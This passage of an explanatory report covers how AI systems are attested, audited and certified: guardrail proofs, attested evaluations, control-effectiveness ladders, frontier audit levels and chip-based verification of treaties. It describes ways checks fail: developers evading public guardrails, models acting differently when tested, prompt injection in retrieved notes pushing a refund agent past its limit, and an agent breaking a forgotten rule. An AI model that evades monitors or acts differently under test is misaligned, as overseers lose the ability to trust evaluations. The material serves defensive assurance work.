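This arrangement keeps private data inside the TEE and avoids exporting gigabytes of kernel memory at every check. But the relying party sees only the verdict and can't repeat the appraisal. A misconfigured or compromised appraiser could sign false passes, so the draft recommends including a hash of the appraiser's own settings in the image evidence.

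The runtime checks happen every 60 seconds by default, and a relying party can request an extra check at any time. Each published verdict has a counter, a timestamp and a signature. If a machine sends nothing for two intervals, the publisher reports a failure. An attacker who silences a machine just after a good report therefore has up to 120 seconds, at the default setting, before the publisher reports the failure. The publisher could also stop publishing, so the relying party sets a time limit for hearing from it.

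Any failure cancels the compliance statements issued for that machine, even if they haven't expired. The draft also recommends that login credentials for the machine's software last no more than two or three intervals, in case news of a failure doesn't reach every service.

The draft puts its AI controls in the same layers instead of adding a fourth. The image evidence includes a signature over the model's weights, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). It also covers the guardrail files and the approved list of data sources. At runtime, monitoring software checks the programs that run the model for unusual system calls and connections. For drift in the model's answers, the draft only provides a place to connect an outside monitoring tool and leaves the format of the drift evidence to a later version.

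Frequent checks still miss attacks they aren't designed to detect. An attacker who changes one value in memory to become an administrator, or who stays within the program's normal behaviour, may trigger no alarm. Checking every 60 seconds limits only how long a detectable change goes unnoticed.

### Revocation and downgrade

When a check fails, the verifier can lower the level or withdraw it. It might still accept a chip with a newly found flaw for low-risk work, but it should reject all new signatures from a stolen key.

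*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should lead to revoking an agent's authority, including a changed prompt or model, a removed tool, a leaked credential, poisoned memory and unusual patterns of calls. The list also includes finishing the task, since the agent then no longer needs access. The paper proposes marking agents as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that an organisation can withdraw an agent's access without deleting the records of what it did.

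Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine instead of repairing it. The replacement has to pass every check itself, and a restarted machine keeps none of the trust it had before.

Replacing a machine doesn't disable the old one. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway that generates new keys whenever it restarts, so clients have to attest it again. But if the operator only stops sending work to an old copy, that copy may keep running with a valid access token for the model provider. Somebody has to revoke the token at the provider to disable it.

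### Do old records keep their level?

Suppose the shop's tool proxy signs its refund lists as AIREP records. A thief copies the proxy's key on 10 March, and the shop revokes the key on 15 March. An auditor then looks at a list dated 1 March.

Under Abak's rule, the list drops to Core despite its date, because the thief could have backdated it. The rule also downgrades genuine records, because an automated verifier can't distinguish them from backdated forgeries by the signature.

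An independent time source can separate them. If an outside witness signed the chain head on 5 March, and the chain up to that head includes the list, the list existed five days before the theft. The list still stays at Core under AIREP, because the Witnessed class requires an unrevoked producer key. Abak leaves this kind of historical check outside the class system, so the auditor would have to report it separately.

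The auditor also has to use the date of the theft as the cut-off, not the date of revocation. Anything signed between 10 and 15 March could be a forgery, even if a witness recorded it at the time. If nobody knows when the thief copied the key, the safe cut-off is the last date the shop can show the key was secure.

Broken hardware is harder to deal with because the flaw existed before anyone announced it. For example, a hardware report from 2024 might be signed on a chip that the attacks published in autumn 2025 can break. An independent timestamp from 2024 shows that nobody forged the report with a key stolen in 2026, but an operator with physical access to the server could already have known of the attack in 2024.

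### Which updates need a new certificate?

Zhou proposes that any change to what a tool-using agent can do should invalidate its certificate, and that a person or organisation must then authorise the agent again. Each certificate contains a hash of the agent's tool list, which enforces this rule for tools. Conversations, memories and user preferences don't affect the hash, because they influence which actions an agent chooses, while its tools determine which actions are possible.

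A system prompt doesn't fit clearly on either side of that line, because rewriting it adds no tools but could make the refund agent approve every complaint. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording an agent's consent to the rules of the services it uses, hashes the prompt together with the model's identifier, the tool list, and settings such as temperature, which controls randomness. When the hash changes, the agent has to review the rules again. Each service can decide how strict to be, so a financial service might require a review after any change and a low-risk one only after a new version.

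Even this broader hash stays the same if a provider changes a model without changing its identifier, and it can stay the same when a closed tool's code changes. The certificate's issuer would need contracts that require model providers and tool operators to announce such changes.

A practical rule is to renew a certificate when an update affects something its claim depends on. If the shop installs a new model, it needs a new certificate for the claim about which model wrote a refund request. If it changes only the gateway's software, that certificate stays valid, but the shop needs to renew the one for the claim that every refund passed the policy check.

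Security patches also change measurements. If the verifier has only the old reference value, a server will fail verification as soon as the shop patches it, which gives the shop a reason to delay patching. The verifier can avoid this by approving the patched version in advance, accepting both versions for a few days, and then rejecting the old one.

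## Does a high level mean that the system behaves well?

A system with a high level can still behave badly. A level rates the evidence for a claim, and most of the claims so far are about which code ran, who holds a key or whether anybody has changed a record. The shop's refund agent could reach AL3 for both of the insurer's questions and still refund everyone who complains, because the policy is too generous or the model is easy to fool.

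Designers can narrow the gap by certifying more useful claims, such as that a safety filter checked a reply or that a model reached a certain score on a test. To see how far this helps, it's worth separating four properties:

| Property | Question | How the refund agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anybody altered the record? | An administrator deletes a refund from the list |
| Coverage | Does the record include everything that matters to the claim? | The log stops after the first thousand refunds |
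| Truth | Did the reported event happen? | The proxy records a €40 refund but sends €400 |
| Quality | Is the model, policy or decision any good? | The policy allows refunds for goods that the shop never sold |

Signatures, witnesses and transparency logs mainly protect integrity. Hardware reports and proofs of inference such as FlashProve can also establish some facts about the computation, such as which model wrote a reply, but not whether a customer's parcel arrived broken. None of them measures quality. Even checking a decision against the shop's own rules can be difficult. Abak's protocol, for example, doesn't require a decision record to identify the exact version of the policy. An auditor might therefore confirm that nobody has altered the record and still not know whether the refund followed the rules in force that day.

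### Records that cover too little

Coverage is easy to overlook because a partial record can pass every integrity check. The 3,413 web-address records described earlier came from Joel Hillier's company, Certisyn. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Certisyn had to exclude 82 of the addresses because it might have read only part of their content. Of these, 74 reached its size limit, and the other eight were compressed files that it had cut off at that limit.

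Certisyn also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between readings, and 294 of them still had the same length in bytes. Software that compared only lengths would have missed almost 99% of the changes, and a TEE could have attested all of its wrong results. Similarly, an auditor who only counts the entries in a refund list would miss a changed amount. Certisyn (2026) has a commercial interest, because it has told the IETF that it owns rights in its draft standard for attesting coverage. It has, however, published the register behind the figures.

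Because of partial readings like these, Ghanem and Al-Bander require a declared scope for every important record. For the shop's refund list, the declaration might be: "Complete to midnight; all refunds sent through the proxy on 3 March; excludes refunds that staff made by hand, which use another system." Without this declaration, the auditor can draw conclusions only about the part observed, whatever the record's evidence grade. The audit report must also give the share of important records with a declared scope.

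A declaration can be false, since the party that produced the record usually writes the declaration too. An auditor can check it against a second count. If the payment service counted 1,204 refunds in a day and the proxy's list for that day has only 1,180, someone has to explain why 24 are missing from the list.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a filter that checks what an AI agent reads, writes or does. Developers often advertise one, but users of an online agent can't see whether it runs. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets a developer prove that the guardrail runs while keeping the agent private.

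An open-source wrapper containing the guardrail starts inside an AWS Nitro enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE. The enclave measures the wrapper but not the private agent, which the developer loads afterward. All the agent's inputs, tool calls and replies pass through the wrapper. To prove that the guardrail ran, the enclave signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and the reply. The user compares the measurement with that of the published code.

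The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running GPT-5.1. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which picks out factual claims and searches the web for evidence. In simulated attacks, they changed a line of the guardrail's code (10 attempts), a byte of the report (100) or a byte of the reply (100), and verification detected every change.

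| Step | Ordinary server | With proof | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's reply in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Agent's reply in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed report took another 0.1 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour because the enclave needs a larger machine to hold the whole system in memory, but that only raises the bill from about $8 a month to about $140.

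The guardrails themselves performed less well. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Loki caught 81% of the false answers but rejected 39% of the true ones. Both kinds of error matter, since a guardrail that blocked everything would catch all unsafe content. For the same reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors who publish a detection rate to publish their false-alarm rate beside it.

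A dishonest developer can study the guardrail's code to find wording that gets past it, because the code must be public for users to check the guardrail's measurement. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. The agent might also attack the wrapper from inside the enclave if a flaw lets it run arbitrary commands, so the researchers suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code.

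Two details of the implementation weaken the evidence further. First, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper called it through OpenRouter's API. The signed report therefore covers the code that sent each text to Llama Guard 3 but not the model that classified it, so the user again has to trust that the named model is the one that ran. Running the guardrail's model inside a TEE would fix this. Second, in the version where the agent itself can offer a proof during a chat, the signed hash covers only the reply, so a reply such as "Yes, that's safe" would have a valid proof whatever the question had been.

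A matching measurement doesn't guarantee that the guardrail loaded all its rules either. The package that silently dropped most of its rules would still have matched its published hash, so a report also needs to cover the rules in memory.

### Linking a test score to the model in use

A test score is more direct evidence of how a model behaves than a proof that a filter ran. But the provider may want to keep the weights secret, and the auditor may want to keep the questions secret so that the provider can't train the model on the answers. The design in *Attestable Audits* lets them run a test without trusting each other:

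1. An enclave starts and shows both parties its measurement.
2. The provider sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a transparency log, together with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.
4. When the provider later offers the model as a service, another enclave hashes the model it receives and shuts down if the hash differs from the tested one.
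5. With each reply, the customer gets a signed statement covering the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the score.

The hash comparison in step 4 would prevent a provider from earning the score with one set of weights and serving another under the same name. A customer who receives a harmful reply can also show a regulator that the reply came from a model that passed the test, which is evidence that the test missed something.

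The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to about 4 bits per weight, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, the researchers also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and an uncompressed version on a GPU:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum: similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
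| ToxicChat: toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens a second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper gives 21.7 times for the GPU, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU.)

Most of the extra overhead came from working without a GPU, and newer hardware removes that obstacle. PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests operations on large models with Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100, and reports less than 11% overhead for common ones. The system covers tests, fine-tuning, compression and whole chat sessions. It also handles datasets too large for protected memory. Training software usually picks records from these datasets at random, so the system hashes each record as the software reads it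 and combines the hashes in a way that gives the same result in any order.

If a provider fine-tunes a tested model, the hash changes and no longer matches the one linked to the score. An attestation of the fine-tuning can show which model the new one came from, but the new model needs its own test because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves.

### What a matching hash leaves open

The same model can get different scores on the same test. On MMLU, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave, 52.6% on an ordinary processor and 48.6% on a processor with twice as many cores. *Attestable Audits* attributes the differences to random sampling. If the pass mark were 50%, the model would have passed in the first two runs and failed in the third.

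The tested model may also differ from the one the provider serves. The design lets a provider test a compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed statement that the enclave made the compressed model from the full one. This statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype's results, the uncompressed model scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU than the compressed one in the enclave, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once.

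Even with identical weights, a service differs from a test in several ways. The prototype's toxicity test shows how large the differences can be:

| | In the toxicity test | In a typical service |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two sentences asking for a helpful response | Long instructions, often hidden from the user |
| Tools | None | Perhaps web search, files or payments |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.3, replies of at most 256 tokens | Whatever the provider chooses |
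| Users | 500 prompts from a dataset, skipping any that were too long | Anyone, including people who keep trying to break it |

A provider could deal with much of this by testing the whole configuration and including hashes of the prompt, tools and sampling settings in the reports from both the test and the service. *R-BED* likewise treats the configured system as the thing to evaluate, because a model that behaves acceptably on its own can exceed its authority once it has tools and reads untrusted text. However, the hashes can't cover what future users will do.

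The text an agent works from also changes during a long task. Wang (2026), on the blog of the software company TrueFoundry, describes a research paper's example of an agent told never to email a contract outside the organisation. It obeyed for dozens of turns, until the conversation grew too long and the software summarised it without including the rule. When the user asked again, the agent sent the contract. The model hadn't changed, so its hash would still have matched.

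A model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The hash can't reveal this, because the tested model and the one in service are the same.

### Why no general test for safety exists

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that better tests can't remove the problem entirely. An agent could run a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the harmless program finishes. This is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve it for every program.

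Real computers have limited memory and time. When those limits are fixed, an algorithm can always find the answer in principle, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, so certifying each agent separately isn't enough.

The paper's title suggests more than the theorem proves. The proof rules out a method that is right about every agent, but not a proof about one particular agent or a filter that also blocks some harmless actions. The shop's payment server can refuse every refund above €100 by comparing two numbers, without predicting what the agent will do.

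### From a control that exists to one that works

A limit like this is useful only if it works, and *R-BED* has a ladder for how well somebody has established that. Its levels are cumulative:

| Level | What somebody has established | For the shop's refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| L0, Present | The control exists and is on record | The shop's documents list a €100 limit |
| L1, Designed | A review found that it works outside the model's judgement, that the model can't get around it and that it fails safely | A reviewer confirms that the payment server enforces the limit |
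| L2, Observed | Its measured effectiveness meets thresholds fixed in advance | The shop tries to force refunds above the limit and few enough succeed |
| L3, Verified | An independent party has verified the measurements | A team with its own reporting line, or an outside body, verifies the results |

A control that misses its threshold stays at L1, and a control tested by its own team can't get above L2. If a high-consequence claim relies on a control, *R-BED* requires at least L2 and expects L3.

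This ladder takes into account how well a system does its job, which attestation doesn't measure. If Llama Guard 3 ran in a TEE with a witnessed log, the record of its work would get the top evidence grade. But it missed 46% of the unsafe content in the test by Jin and colleagues, so any reasonable threshold for missed content would keep it at L1 or below.

A strict threshold requires many tests without a failure, as it does when rerunning replies. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% takes 29 such tests, while showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

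*R-BED* works through an invented example similar to the shop's. Hidden instructions in retrieved notes cause a support agent to request a refund above its limit in 3 of 20 tests. When testers force 25 such requests, no money goes out, but the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to 13.7%, above the 10% threshold. The claim that the server blocks these refunds therefore remains unresolved.

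The developers then add an independent check on the server, and reviewers from outside the team force 60 requests. None succeeds, which lowers the upper end of the interval to 6%. The model still follows the hidden instructions, but the server stops the payment. The agent still gets only a 30-day pilot with 5% of customer requests, because there is no evidence yet from real use that the system blocks every unauthorised refund.

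Nobody has yet tested whether *R-BED* leads to better decisions. *R-BED* also acknowledges that an unsafe system's records could satisfy every rule if the tests were poor.

### Will people read a level as a safety mark?

A certificate with the highest level on a scale can be mistaken for a safety rating, and developers have an incentive to let that happen. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising a proof that a guardrail ran as a proof of safety. They also expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgement about which guardrails are good. A developer who wants to mislead those users could pick a weak guardrail and present genuine proofs that it ran. Audits have the same problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that a high grade provides only "well-attested irrelevance" if the audit is badly designed.

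One reply is that claims must be narrow and exact to be checkable. A verifier can settle which model wrote a refund request by comparing hashes and checking signatures. Those checks can't settle whether the agent is safe, partly because people disagree about what "safe" means. As Franco and Gershenson point out, a program that benefits one person may harm another. If a certificate claimed that an agent was safe, its signature would show only who held that opinion. Abak takes the narrow approach and lists what each AIREP class establishes "and nothing more".

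This is a good reason to keep the claims narrow, but it doesn't stop people from reading them broadly. Someone who sees only "AL3" on a website can't tell whether it refers to a key, a model or a whole system. Issuers could reduce the confusion by never giving a level without its claim. For the refund agent, after the shop has moved the proxy's key into a TPM and had the refund limit tested, the insurer might receive three lines:

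- AL3: the model with this hash wrote this refund request.
- AL2: every refund on the proxy's list for 3 March passed the policy check. The list excludes refunds made by hand.
- L3: the payment server blocked all 60 forced attempts to exceed the refund limit.

The last line is probably the most useful to the insurer for estimating how much money the shop could lose, and it is the only one that depends on someone having tested what happens when the agent misbehaves.

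## Who issues these certificates, and what do human audits add?

The shop's insurer now has certified claims about the refund agent, but none about the company that developed the agent's model. A hardware report can show which weights a server loaded, but not why managers thought the model was safe to release, whether they overruled their own testers, or whether the company also runs a riskier, undisclosed model. To find out, somebody has to read internal documents, interview staff and inspect data centres.

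*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes audits of this kind for frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are at most a year behind the best available. The paper describes four ways an auditor could be right about one system and still wrong about the company:

- The auditor examines the well-behaved public product and misses an internal version with fewer safeguards.
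- After the audit, the company changes a filter, a prompt or the list of tools.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous when an agent combines them.
- The public service is secure but the training servers aren't, so a thief can copy the weights and run them without any safeguards.

Signed evidence is most useful for detecting changes made after the audit, because editing the configuration changes its hash. For the other problems, someone has to decide what else to examine.

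### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can provide:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Continuing checks | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | None specified | $300,000–600,000 |
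| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth, safety documents, computing records, and staff from several departments | Whether the audited models are the ones in use | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and any system, process or decision | Automated monitoring of models, deployments and computing use | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus buildings and staff at short notice, with several independent audit teams | Monitoring of all risk-relevant systems, designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

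An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on the company's own statements, but it can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure, so they can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 auditors should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but could miss a scheme that compromised their monitoring tools. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a rich company determined to cheat. Auditors would arrive unannounced, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and reward whistleblowers who report computing power the company hasn't accounted for.

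Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-1 was already feasible when their paper came out in January 2026, and they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year. They suggested that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Signed evidence becomes important only at the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. AAL-2 auditors use statistical tests to check that the audited model matches the deployed one, much as an outside customer might. AAL-3 adds logs and computing records with cryptographic proof of their origin, and AAL-4 adds hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure. A company could offer some of this evidence at lower levels. For example, an attested hash of the weights would give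 an AAL-2 auditor better evidence of which model is in use than a statistical test. But even AAL-4 auditors would need to visit buildings, because logs can't cover a data centre that its owner never connected to the logging system.

Attestation can also make companies more willing to grant access. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have tried software from the non-profit OpenMined. It runs an evaluation in secure hardware on Nvidia H100s, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. So far they have used it only on small systems outside production.

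When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This is stricter than AIREP's rule for missing evidence. They also want an independent non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, they require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

Readers could confuse AAL-3 with AL3, Ganesan's level for a key in a TEE, or with NIST's login levels, which already use the name "AAL". A supplier advertising "AAL3" might mean only that its staff log in with a hardware key.

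### Do accountants already have the answer?

Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that much of this work repeats what accountants settled long ago. ISAE 3000 is an international standard for independent assurance about anything other than past financial accounts. It has two levels:

- *Limited assurance* leads to a negative conclusion, that the auditor found nothing to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.
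- *Reasonable assurance* leads to a positive opinion, for example that the claim is correct in all material respects.

The sample conclusions in *Frontier AI Auditing* follow a similar pattern. At AAL-1, the auditor reports finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor confirms that it reproduced the company's own tests.

ISAE 3000 also requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor can give an opinion on whether a hiring system's selection rates for men and women differ by no more than a stated amount, but not on whether the system is "fair".

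ISAE 3000 has already been tried on a large scale in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission based the audit method on the standard and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, auditors coped well with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because almost no agreed criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own. Two firms could therefore examine the same recommendation system and reach different conclusions.

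Auditors also lack guidance on systems that give different answers to the same question. Nobody has settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample, or how much variation makes a claim materially wrong.

Brown writes for BABL AI, an auditing company that pressed the Commission to use ISAE 3000 and trains algorithm auditors, so it has an interest in the outcome. The argument is still persuasive on matters such as independence, evidence and the wording of reports. It is less persuasive for AAL-4, because Brundage and colleagues found no settled definition of "very high assurance" in the auditing literature and borrowed from arms control instead. For ordinary audits, the two approaches complement each other, because the AALs specify how much time and access the auditors get and ISAE 3000 specifies how they form and state an opinion.

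### Who issues certificates today

The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, also sells assessments. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that it announced on 14 October 2026:

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model and datasets | For now, preparation for the official EU assessment |
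| Language model applications | Test results of the finished application, such as correctness and toxicity | An independent evaluation |
| AI risk management | How the company identifies and controls a product's risks | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |

The language model tests cover the customer's own prompts, data and guardrails as well as the underlying model, so they test something closer to the real service than the model alone. The Mark of Trust comes from the risk management scheme, so it doesn't show that a product did well in those tests.

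The EU AI Act requires an outside conformity assessment before some biometric systems can be sold. The assessor must be a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has designated for this work. In March, BSI (2026) announced temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council, and its German competitor DEKRA announced accreditation for the same systems that month. Accreditation confirms that an organisation is competent to do the assessments, but doesn't make it a notified body. Biometric Update reported in October that neither company had announced a designation.

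BSI (2026) explained in a July webinar that a notified body may demand further evidence, and must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. Developers have more time before they need such an assessment, because an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The UK has so far concentrated on building a market for assurance. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), counted over 524 companies in this market. It estimated that they contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and forecast £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. The forecast is very uncertain. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* repeats it but also quotes an industry representative who expects only sixfold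 growth in a decade.

Two of the roadmap's promises have since led to new institutions. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, with £10.5 million of funding. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the roadmap's £11 million innovation fund. In June a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, began a one-year term. It is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information auditors need from their clients. techUK's *One year on* reported in September that all three were under way.

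These steps prepare for certifying auditors rather than AI systems. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, techUK expects a professional certification scheme to start with AI auditing. None of this gives auditors a right of access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models.

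### A licence that software can read

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate with more legal force, a signed licence to use one AI system for one purpose in one country. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. Each score would have to reach a threshold that depends on the country and the use.

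Suppose a hospital system needs at least 70 on each of five measures and scores 90, 85, 80, 75 and 60. Its average is 78, but the authority would refuse the licence because of the 60. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval also has to reach the threshold.

The licence would state the permitted use, any conditions, the version of the rules and an expiry date. It would also contain a hash of the full evidence file, so nobody could later replace the test results behind the decision. A hospital's software could check the licence before starting the system, and the authority could suspend the licence after a serious incident.

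Saparning's scoring rule defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, and the third-party score as the size of the effects on others. Taken literally, these definitions would give a more harmful system higher scores on both scales and let it pass more easily, so both scales would have to be reversed. The scheme also needs agreed tests for all five scores, which Brown identifies as the main thing that AI auditing lacks. A legislature would have to decide who may grant these licences and what happens to a company that operates without one, because a signature can't create legal authority.

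### How mature is the technical evidence?

The signed evidence that AAL-3 and AAL-4 call for is still at an early stage. For example, the June release of TRACE, OPAQUE's record format for AI agents, was labelled *TRACE v0.1*, and Kainan and Hershman described version 0.2 as a draft due for ratification in October.

When OPAQUE handed TRACE to the Linux Foundation in August, the foundation reported almost 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the figure is a poor measure of how many companies rely on it. The foundation also named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

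OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is a newer specification for developers who send their model weights to a customer's servers. The weights stay encrypted until the server proves, by remote attestation, that it meets conditions the developer approved. A key broker then sends the decryption key in a form that only that server can decrypt.

Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, found that the public demonstration runs the broker and the server as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite has 91 checks across four levels, but it skips the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. A pass at the fourth level therefore shows that the reference code follows the protocol, but doesn't show that any chip is secure.

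OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. Those runs are more relevant evidence, but a stolen attestation key would still defeat the scheme.

As of 22 May 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offered a hardware-backed certificate tying an output to its input, the model's weights and the TEE that ran it, according to a review of their documentation in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). The nearest products were signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning. These let the provider recognise its own model's reasoning when a customer sends it back, but they don't give an outsider evidence about the whole computation.

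Ansari estimates that attested inference could reach such services in two to three years and that certificates for each output will take roughly five to ten. The longer estimate looks too cautious, because *Laminator* produced signed statements of this kind for small models in 2024, and FlashProve has since proved outputs of a 400-billion-parameter model by a different method. Ansari attributes the lack of attested inference to vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology. The survey leaves out smaller companies, which might already offer more.

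### When the seller writes the standard

OPAQUE sells confidential computing software, and its partners AMD and Intel sell the chips that produce TRACE's hardware evidence. All three benefit if customers come to expect such evidence. A standard can be accurate and still favour its authors. It could make hardware reports easier to record than zero-knowledge proofs, or leave out attacks that its authors' products can't stop. AMD, for instance, treats physical attacks as out of scope.

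There are good reasons to involve these companies anyway. They know the hardware, and TRACE relies on existing public standards such as RATS and EAT, which OPAQUE doesn't control. OPAQUE (2026) argues that without a shared format, each vendor would produce its own records and customers couldn't compare them. Its platform chief, Imran Siddique, said that runtime evidence works as a standard only if the vendor producing it doesn't control the standard. That is the best argument for neutral governance, and OPAQUE has acted on it by handing over the specification.

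Neutral governance stops OPAQUE from changing the rules alone, but vendors with similar interests could still agree on rules that suit them all, so it matters who else takes part.

BSI faces a similar conflict. Experts led by BSI developed EN 18286, a standard for the quality management that the EU AI Act requires. In July, BSI told companies in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with the Act. BSI also sells assessments connected with the Act and belongs to the UK consortium that is writing the skills framework for assurance work.

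Two safeguards make BSI's position more acceptable. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the group behind EN 18286 included regulators, academics, civil society representatives and other certification bodies. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, also assessed BSI's competence before accrediting it to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. TRACE would benefit from the same safeguards, with votes for customers, auditors and security researchers, and tests on real hardware by someone who doesn't sell that hardware.

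### Certificates for international agreements

Signed evidence has to meet the highest demands when governments want to check each other. Ansari evaluates 20 methods for governing AI in use and rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI itself.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, propose that AI chips sign a certificate for every large job they run. Suppose that two countries agree not to deploy a powerful model widely until it has passed certain safety tests. The scheme could work like this:

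1. Before starting a job, the operator declares whether it is training a model or using one, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. System software on the chips checks the declaration against the code and data. It can't rely on labels, because an operator could disguise a forbidden model's weights as ordinary output.
3. The software runs the agreed tests, or signs a record that lets inspectors run them later.
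4. The chips sign a certificate of what they did.

Inspectors also need to know that they have received every certificate. The chips could keep a count that the operator can't reset, or each certificate could state how much computing time the job used. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If a country's certificates add up to only 6.5 million, the country has to explain the other 700,000.

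All of this depends on *secure boot*, a feature that makes a chip start only with approved system software. The chip also needs a signing key that the operator can't read, and any tampering has to leave traces. Confidential computing would let inspectors run secret tests on a secret model, but Baker and colleagues treat it as optional.

Current chips probably aren't secure enough. The paper cites an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. A country may also distrust the company that designed the chip, which is usually not a problem for a hospital or an insurer. Inspectors could strip a random sample of chips layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the published design. They would also have to check the design for hidden back doors. If they found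 a flaw in the hardware, the countries might have to replace millions of chips.

A stricter option is to approve each job before it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "workload approval", in which chips run a job only after a verifier has signed it off. The paper rates this as moderately feasible within two to five years, but the verifier might need extensive access to the developer's algorithms, and existing chips would be hard to protect against tampering. Whoever controls the approvals could also shut down another country's AI, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree to any enforcement.

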